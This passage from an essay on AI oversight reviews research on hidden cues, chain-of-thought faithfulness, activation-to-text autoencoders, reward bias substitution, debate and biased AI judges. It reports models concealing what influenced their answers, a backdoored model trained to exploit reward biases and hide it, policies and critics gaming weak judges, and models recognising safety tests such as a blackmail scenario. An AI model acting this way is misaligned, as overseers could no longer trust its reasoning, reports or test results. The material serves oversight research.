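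They needed to find out what the classifier was using from the inside. A language model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list in terms of units that are easier to interpret. If $\mathbf x$ is the list, the autoencoder approximates it as

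$$\mathbf x\approx \mathbf b+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf v_i.$$

Each $\mathbf v_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. The autoencoder learns many more features than there are numbers in the list (64 times as many in this experiment), but training penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once. No one specifies in advance what the features should mean, so people work that out after training by looking at the texts in which each feature is most active.

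SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's success on the training data. If $m$ is the loss, the contribution of feature $i$ is roughly $m(\text{with } f_i=0)-m(\text{unchanged})$. A fast approximation makes it possible to estimate this for very many features. In this case, 67 features mattered enough to examine.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, because they seemed to concern gender. Some promoted words associated with women, for example.
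3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's last layer on the original data with those features still switched off.

| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Matches profession, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
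| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled worst. After retraining, the classifier identified profession about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no new labels. They only had to recognize gender as irrelevant when they saw it, without having suspected it in advance.

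Removing the neurons in the fourth row still worked less well, even though they were chosen with the help of the balanced data. When the researchers tried to choose neurons by inspection, they could interpret almost none of them. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that this is a general problem, arguing that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that much of the earlier difficulty came from quirks of older designs and weak tools. If so, overseers might not need autoencoders, but they would still have to judge which of the cues they find are legitimate.

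The researchers interpreted the features using a large collection of general text, which presumably mentions male nurses and female professors, so they may have had information that the hard version is supposed to withhold. Marks thinks the biographies alone would have been enough, since anyone could see from them that a feature responds to female pronouns. The biographies couldn't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but a model is unlikely to learn such a feature.

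A more serious limitation is that gender is an easy cue to recognize and reject. Marks expects the inspection step to fail if one classifier uses a feature for "true" and the other uses a feature for "true according to smart people." Both features would be active on nearly the same statements, so inspecting examples would not show which was which, and telling the features apart would be as hard as telling the classifiers apart. A feature for the questioner's education would still be a warning sign if it affected which answer the model gave and not just the wording.

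Marks is more hopeful about cases of measurement tampering. In the diamond vault, a classifier that predicts what the cameras will show has to depend on the cameras for every input, while one that tracks the diamond itself has much less need to. An overseer may be able to detect that dependence without finding a feature that represents the truth.

SHIFT also misses any cue that the autoencoders don't capture, because that cue won't appear on any list of features. In Pythia-70M, the autoencoders did not capture 1% to 15% of the variation in internal activity.

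### Asking the model to reason aloud

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it doesn't require suspecting a particular cue first, and it would be the easiest way to find unseen cues if models reliably wrote down what influenced them. To test whether they do, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors answer C. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

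*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that hints of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning had made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

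Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. They were lowest for hints that encouraged the model to be consistent (35.5%) and for hints about what the user believed (53.9%). These rates are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, because they depend on who judges the reasoning. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

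An overseer who reads only the final answers will usually miss the cue. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information, though some of the omissions may be ordinary summarizing, since final answers are much shorter than the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests both cues that are stated outright and cues that models have to infer. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Either a plain summary states the user's politics, or the model has to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The cue is either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model appears to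 have called.

The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's preference while the reasoning never stated a decision to do so. If $c$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, this rate is

$$c\,(1-v).$$

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, the rate is 30%.

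All 15 open models tested stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. The rate of unstated influence was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. Failure to understand the raw material does not explain these results. Each of the 11 models checked identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, and the difference between stated and inferred preferences remained when the models rated both kinds of cue as equally clear.

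Instructions did not reliably help. Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source reduced the difference between tools and messages for seven models and increased it for four. In four of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because unstated influence from messages increased. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

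Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, judge whether each answer had been tailored to the user, which it did with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73. When it could also read the reasoning, the AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in messages and did not detectably rise for cues from tools. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor a little in every condition. The written reasoning therefore added little in the cases where overseers would most need it.

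All these experiments measure how often models fail to mention cues that the researchers had planted and could name. Models may be even less likely to mention a cue such as a faint statistical pattern in their reasoning. That omission would not necessarily be concealment, because training on answers rewards a model for using a cue, not for describing it, and the model may be unable to describe it.

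A model's use of a cue is sometimes easier to detect from its internal activations than from its written reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning were as accurate as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied afterward were more accurate. But developers have to train such a probe on examples of the cue, so it can't reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

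Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to train a language model to describe a model's internal activity in words. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open-ended questions about that activity. This is more flexible than a probe that gives only a number or a single word, but the overseer still has to think of the right question.

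Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of internal activity, $h$, and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, $\hat h$. If $\bar h$ is the average activity, the share of the variation that the description preserves is

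$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the training relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

This method helped researchers find an unseen cue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on, from slight and misleading cues, that the user was really a Russian speaker. One such message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions began referring to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated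 the prompt into English but not the response. The model had apparently learned to guess the user's native language because it predicted the language of the response.

The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Like adding a tag to an X-ray, this tests a cue by intervention, but here the hypothesis came from the description.

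A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. Its training included invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the text descriptions could find the cause without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help, because their features showed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. However, the descriptions did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and the results depended on which layer the researchers examined. An agent that could search the invented documents also did well without seeing the model's internal activity.

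The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in a text. The researchers could check only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking may be more reliable or less reliable than these, so the researchers use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

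Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The tools are still improving. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), a preliminary report, found that a revised method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers identified the intermediate steps of its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

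### Cues that no human word fits

Most of these methods depend on a person recognizing the cue. People can name the snow in the wolf photos, the pronouns in the biographies and the Russian speaker. But a model could also use a pattern that matches no human concept, and some non-robust features may be patterns of this kind. A person inspecting the corresponding feature would see examples with nothing obvious in common.

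Translation into text doesn't avoid this problem. A description might render such a cue in the nearest available words, which could mislead a reader, or it might omit the cue as part of the 20% to 40% of the variation that the text doesn't preserve. The two copies of the model could also develop a private code, in which a description means one thing to a reader and another to the copy that reconstructs the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the preserved information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But this doesn't show whether words can express everything the model uses.

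An overseer can test a cue without knowing what it is. Suppose a model predicts which patients will get worse, and one of its features is active in 200 of 1,000 scans, but doctors can't see anything those 200 have in common. The overseer can switch the feature off and compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. If accuracy falls from 85% to 80% at the original hospital and by a similar amount at several others, the feature probably carries real information about the illness. If accuracy falls at the original hospital but rises elsewhere, the model was using the feature as a shortcut.

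This test needs outcome data and is limited by what those data can show. Even if a cue predicts an illness in every setting, doctors might object to using it if they understood it. Without outcome data or a name for the cue, the overseer can establish that the model depends on something, but has little basis for deciding whether it should.

### When a model recognizes a test

Behavioral tests rely on the assumption that a model will act the same way in real use as it did when tested. That assumption can fail if the model detects cues that distinguish tests from real use, such as an artificial scenario or the typical format of an exam question. The people who wrote the test may not be aware of these cues.

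Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of a developer's tests. If the tests were a random sample of real situations, the developer could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of real situations. But if the model recognizes every test and behaves differently when it does, the results are not evidence of how often it misbehaves in real use, and running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not help.

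Some recognition shows up in written reasoning. For 11 of their 15 models, Gema and colleagues found signs of it in less than 5% of transcripts in every condition. The rate reached 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling when the cue was stated plainly in the user's message. Removing these transcripts barely changed the differences they found between cues from tools and cues in messages.

A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't always appear in its stated reasoning. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model is given information that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer in one run, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. However, a description of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

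Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this systematically by translating the activity at 50 random points in each response into descriptions. They marked a response if any of its descriptions indicated a test. They marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. They marked more than 5% of responses in 10 of the 16 tests they examined. In seven of those 10, there was no mention of being tested in the written reasoning.

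Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower it, and artificially strengthening or weakening the model's internal representation of being tested raised or lowered it accordingly. The measure can rank tests by how recognizable they are, but it does not give the probability that a model has recognized one. In the blackmail test, the measure detected recognition less often than reading the model's written reasoning did, because the 50 random points often missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested.

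As with race in medical images, these measurements show that the cue is available, not that the model's good behavior depends on it. Developers can check whether it does by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether the behavior changes. Like Pfungst with the blinders, they are testing a specific suspicion, but they can suppress only the representations they have found.

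## Changing what labelers can see or what models may use

An overseer who finds that a model relies on a cue its labelers cannot perceive can stop the model from using the cue or make the cue perceptible to the labelers. Removing the cue discards any accurate information it carried, and the model may switch to another cue. Making it perceptible takes time and often requires a second AI system, which may also rely on cues people cannot perceive.

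### Hiding cues from the model

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried to hide patients' race, age and sex from models that read medical images. Nobody knows exactly which features of a chest X-ray reveal race, so the researchers distorted whole images at random. They hoped this would spoil the patterns that reveal a patient's group more than it spoiled the signs of disease. They rotated X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and warped them as a fisheye lens would. They distorted brain scans in the same ways, but rotated, slanted and shrank them less.

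To see how much was hidden, they trained models to predict these attributes from original images and from distorted ones.

| Attribute predicted | AUC, original images | AUC, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, from chest X-ray | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Black, from chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| White, from chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Sex, from chest X-ray | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Age over 75, from brain scan | 0.66 | 0.54 |
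| Sex, from brain scan | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Diagnosis suffered only a little. The average AUC for ten X-ray findings, such as pneumonia, fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

The gains in fairness on X-rays were also small. The gap in error rates between racial groups shrank from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points, the gap between age groups from 20.8 to 17.9, and the gap between the sexes from 2.7 to 2.1. The uncertainty ranges before and after overlap heavily, and the gap in AUC between age groups grew slightly. The gap between the sexes shrank by the largest proportion even though the distorted X-rays still revealed sex almost perfectly, so hiding sex from the model probably didn't cause the reduction. On brain scans, the gap in error rates between age groups fell by more than half, from 27.3 to 12.8 points, but the test set had only 243 scans.

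This method needs no record of anyone's race and no theory about the cue. Developers can use it on a finished model by averaging the model's predictions over distorted copies of each image, which reduced the racial gap in error rates to 4.7 points. But distortion can alter signs of disease as well as artifacts. For example, slanting an X-ray changes the heart's proportions, which doctors use to recognize an enlarged heart. Methods such as SHIFT are more selective because they remove only chosen features inside the model, but someone has to recognize each feature first.

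### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers often try to correct reward models' preference for long answers by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this remedy in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used a reward model to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times.

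| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Expressing doubt takes words, so penalizing length also discourages expressing doubt.

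Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the pressure to earn reward moves from one cue to another. Flattery did not change significantly in their experiment, but a length penalty could favor it in other cases. They examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

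Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, which is a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from an audit set can reliably tell whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another cue or went too far and made the policy worse. This is true even if the auditors know the real quality of every answer in the set. The problem is that the set does not contain the answers the policy will write after training, and those depend on what it wrote beforehand. With the usual penalty for straying from its starting point, the best policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

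$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training makes high-reward answers more common, but only among answers that the starting model sometimes gives.

For example, suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for a confident one, and $\beta=1$. Developers then remove the point for length. They use the corrected reward to train two models, each of which initially gives long answers half the time and confident answers half the time.

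- In model A, length and confidence are unrelated. Training makes 73% of its answers confident whether or not length earns a point, so the correction only makes its answers shorter.
- In model B, every long answer is hedged and every short one is confident. Before the correction, both kinds earn 1 point, so half of the answers remain confident. Afterward, only the short, confident answers earn a point, and their share rises to 73%.

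The developers would use the same audit set for both models, so every score from it would be the same. But the correction works without side effects for model A and makes model B more confident. If model B had good reasons for its doubts, its answers also get worse.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. None gave enough evidence to show that a bias was gone rather than moved. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the researchers' own retests. Twelve others showed that quality improved after training or selection, but did not measure whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality.

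One retest shows how an audit can mislead. A published method for correcting length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to all questions. But among answers to the same question, all four leading reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

The test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend examines what the policy does:

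1. Choose at least two starting models from different families. Train each one briefly with the reward model, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Do this with the original reward model and with the corrected one.
2. Compare the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery.
3. Report these changes alongside the usual audit scores, and report whether the correction changed the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all the rankings the same, but it affects training as much as halving $\beta$.

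They prove that measurements of this kind can distinguish the outcomes if testers can measure true quality and track every cue the bias might move to. Testers cannot track a cue they don't know about, so a good result rules out substitution only among the cues they measured.

Recent methods differ in how much of this evidence they provide. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched off ten internal features associated with formatting in each of six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, but that is a fixed benchmark of the kind the proof covers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also trained policies with its corrected reward model and tested that model's sensitivity to length and flattery.

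Removing one cue does not always strengthen others. When Stojnić and colleagues suppressed compression traces in image models, sensitivity to resizing and camera traces fell too, probably because compression and camera traces occupy the same fine detail in the pixels, so hiding one damages the signal that carries the other. They contrast this with a 2023 study of visible shortcuts, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. In a language model, length and confidence are separate properties of an answer, so the model can reduce one while increasing the other. The training also differed, because Stojnić and colleagues' added layer had to hide a trace while changing the model's output as little as possible, whereas the language model's training still reinforced anything that earned reward. Neither experiment shows which difference matters more.

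### Showing labelers more

Developers can show labelers a fuller log or another camera view, or give them tools, such as a way to run a program instead of only reading it. For material that labelers still can't read or interpret, researchers have tried having AI systems report what it contains, either through debate or through consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer to a judge.

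*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested an extreme case in which the judge could not see the evidence. Two models looked at a picture and gave different answers to a question about it. They described the picture and argued for their answers to a judge that could read only text. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Model that saw the picture | Its own accuracy (%) | Judge's accuracy after consultancy (%) | Judge's accuracy after debate (%) |
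|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

The judge never saw the pictures, but it settled disputes about them better than the models that had. Some of the improvement may have come from better reasoning, because the judge had about 32 billion parameters and each of the other models had about 7 billion. The method also never examines questions on which both models make the same mistake.

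Other experiments hide a written passage from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual version, in which both debaters read the passage and the judge sees only their arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can also read the passage. Some of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding the right evidence and showing it to the judge. That helps when a labeler has too much to read, but a debater cannot quote a faint pattern in an X-ray to a labeler who cannot see it.

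In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues gave weaker AI judges whole programming and logic problems, each with a proposed answer. Adding a critic that classified the answer as right or wrong improved the judge's macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, though one of those gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it recognized wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit.

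Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people without expertise for several experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with one AI consultant left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, so debate mostly corrected misleading beliefs and still left people wrong in more than 40% of cases. Participants were more accurate when they were confident, and in the debate and group-discussion experiments, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the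 time.

AI judges benefited less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model, saw its accuracy fall from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for plans that replace human labelers with weaker, trusted models.

Part of the difficulty may be that debaters have to defend a fixed position. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers change their minds and asked them to find the point on which they disagreed. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes that the advisers are trying to find the truth. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it.

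Debate can also affect what a policy learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as a judge that saw each solution but not the private reasoning behind it. When the judge worked alone, the policy learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. When the same policy also learned to criticize solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

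In early runs, though, the critic exploited the judge too. The judge favored length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Giving the judge more information worked only after the researchers restricted another cue, length.

### How assistance misleads people

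An assistant can mislead people without lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that an earlier study of consultancy found many human errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that an adviser can steer a judge with true statements by choosing how to frame them.

People also have to decide how much to trust an assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts. When the assistant showed its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, people tended to rely on it too much. When it showed only search results, or arguments for both sides, they did no better than people without help, even when the assistant was right, which may mean they ignored it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)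 suggests another option: collecting labels from people and AI systems separately, then combining them. This prevents the assistant from influencing the person, but the person also learns nothing from it.

### The AI judge's own cues

An AI judge's preferences may depend on cues that its human overseers cannot see. Many studies report that AI judges favor their own writing, but this bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may actually be better.

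*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, so hiding names offers little protection. Removing the scoring instructions did not weaken the bias.

Even this comparison does not prove that a judge favors an answer because the judge wrote it. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also accept the same mistake in any other model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a judge favors its own wrong answers more than it favors similar wrong answers from an equally capable model.

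Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models judge selections instead of written answers. Without labels showing whose selections they were scoring, the judges no longer favored their own. But they gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as someone else's, even when the labels were false.

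Together, these results suggest that judges respond both to what they are told about authorship and to something in the writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a judge finds a text, and other research in which judges favored models that behave like them. A person reading an answer cannot tell how predictable it is to a particular model. If developers train a policy with a judge from the same family, the policy could earn reward for a familiar style that no human labeler would notice or care about. Adding judges from other families would help expose this, but would not reveal a preference that all the models share.

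### Teaching people the cue

People can sometimes learn the cue themselves. In 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that top players could learn from AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept those that were unusual in human games and that another version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and tried some new positions.

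All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterward, by varying amounts. With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment cannot establish what share of AlphaZero's advantage they acquired, or how much of the improvement came from practice. Chess is also an unusually favorable case. Game results had already shown that AlphaZero's judgment was better than people's, so a grandmaster who found a move strange had good reason to study it.

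In 2024, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to identify cues that a model had found in photographs of faces. They had trained the model to predict from mugshots which defendants judges would jail. The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. The researchers created pairs of artificial faces that the model rated differently and asked people to describe the differences. People noticed that some faces looked better groomed and some looked fuller. Judges were less likely to jail defendants with either feature, and neither feature merely reflected race or another characteristic that psychologists had already studied. The two features explained only part of what the model had found in the faces.

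The chess players learned a cue because it led to better moves. The mugshot model was trained on judges' decisions, so its accuracy showed that grooming influenced judges, but not that well-groomed defendants were safer to release. Once people can name such a cue, they can compare it with outcomes and warn judges to ignore it if it is irrelevant.

### Choosing between the remedies

Developers should remove a cue they know is an artifact, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and then check what the model uses instead. Removal is harder to justify when the cue may be valid. The network that predicted knee pain used information in X-rays that the standard grade missed, and hiding that information would have preserved the radiologists' mistake.

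Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with a cue and 84% of the time without it. In some unfamiliar settings the cue is misleading, and a model that uses it is right only 60% of the time. If those settings make up a fraction $q$ of future cases, keeping the cue gives better overall accuracy when

$$0.90(1-q)+0.60q>0.84,\qquad\text{that is, when } q<0.2.$$

Developers might still remove it at a lower $q$ if the extra mistakes were especially dangerous or fell mostly on one group of patients.

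They often won't know $q$. In that case, they can keep two versions of the model, one with the cue and one without, and investigate a random sample of the cases where the versions disagree. If the cue proves valid, they can try to teach labelers to see it. People may never learn to see some valid cues, but an instrument can sometimes measure them. A doctor who cannot judge the width of a retinal blood vessel by eye can still read a measurement of it and check whether a model's prediction makes sense.
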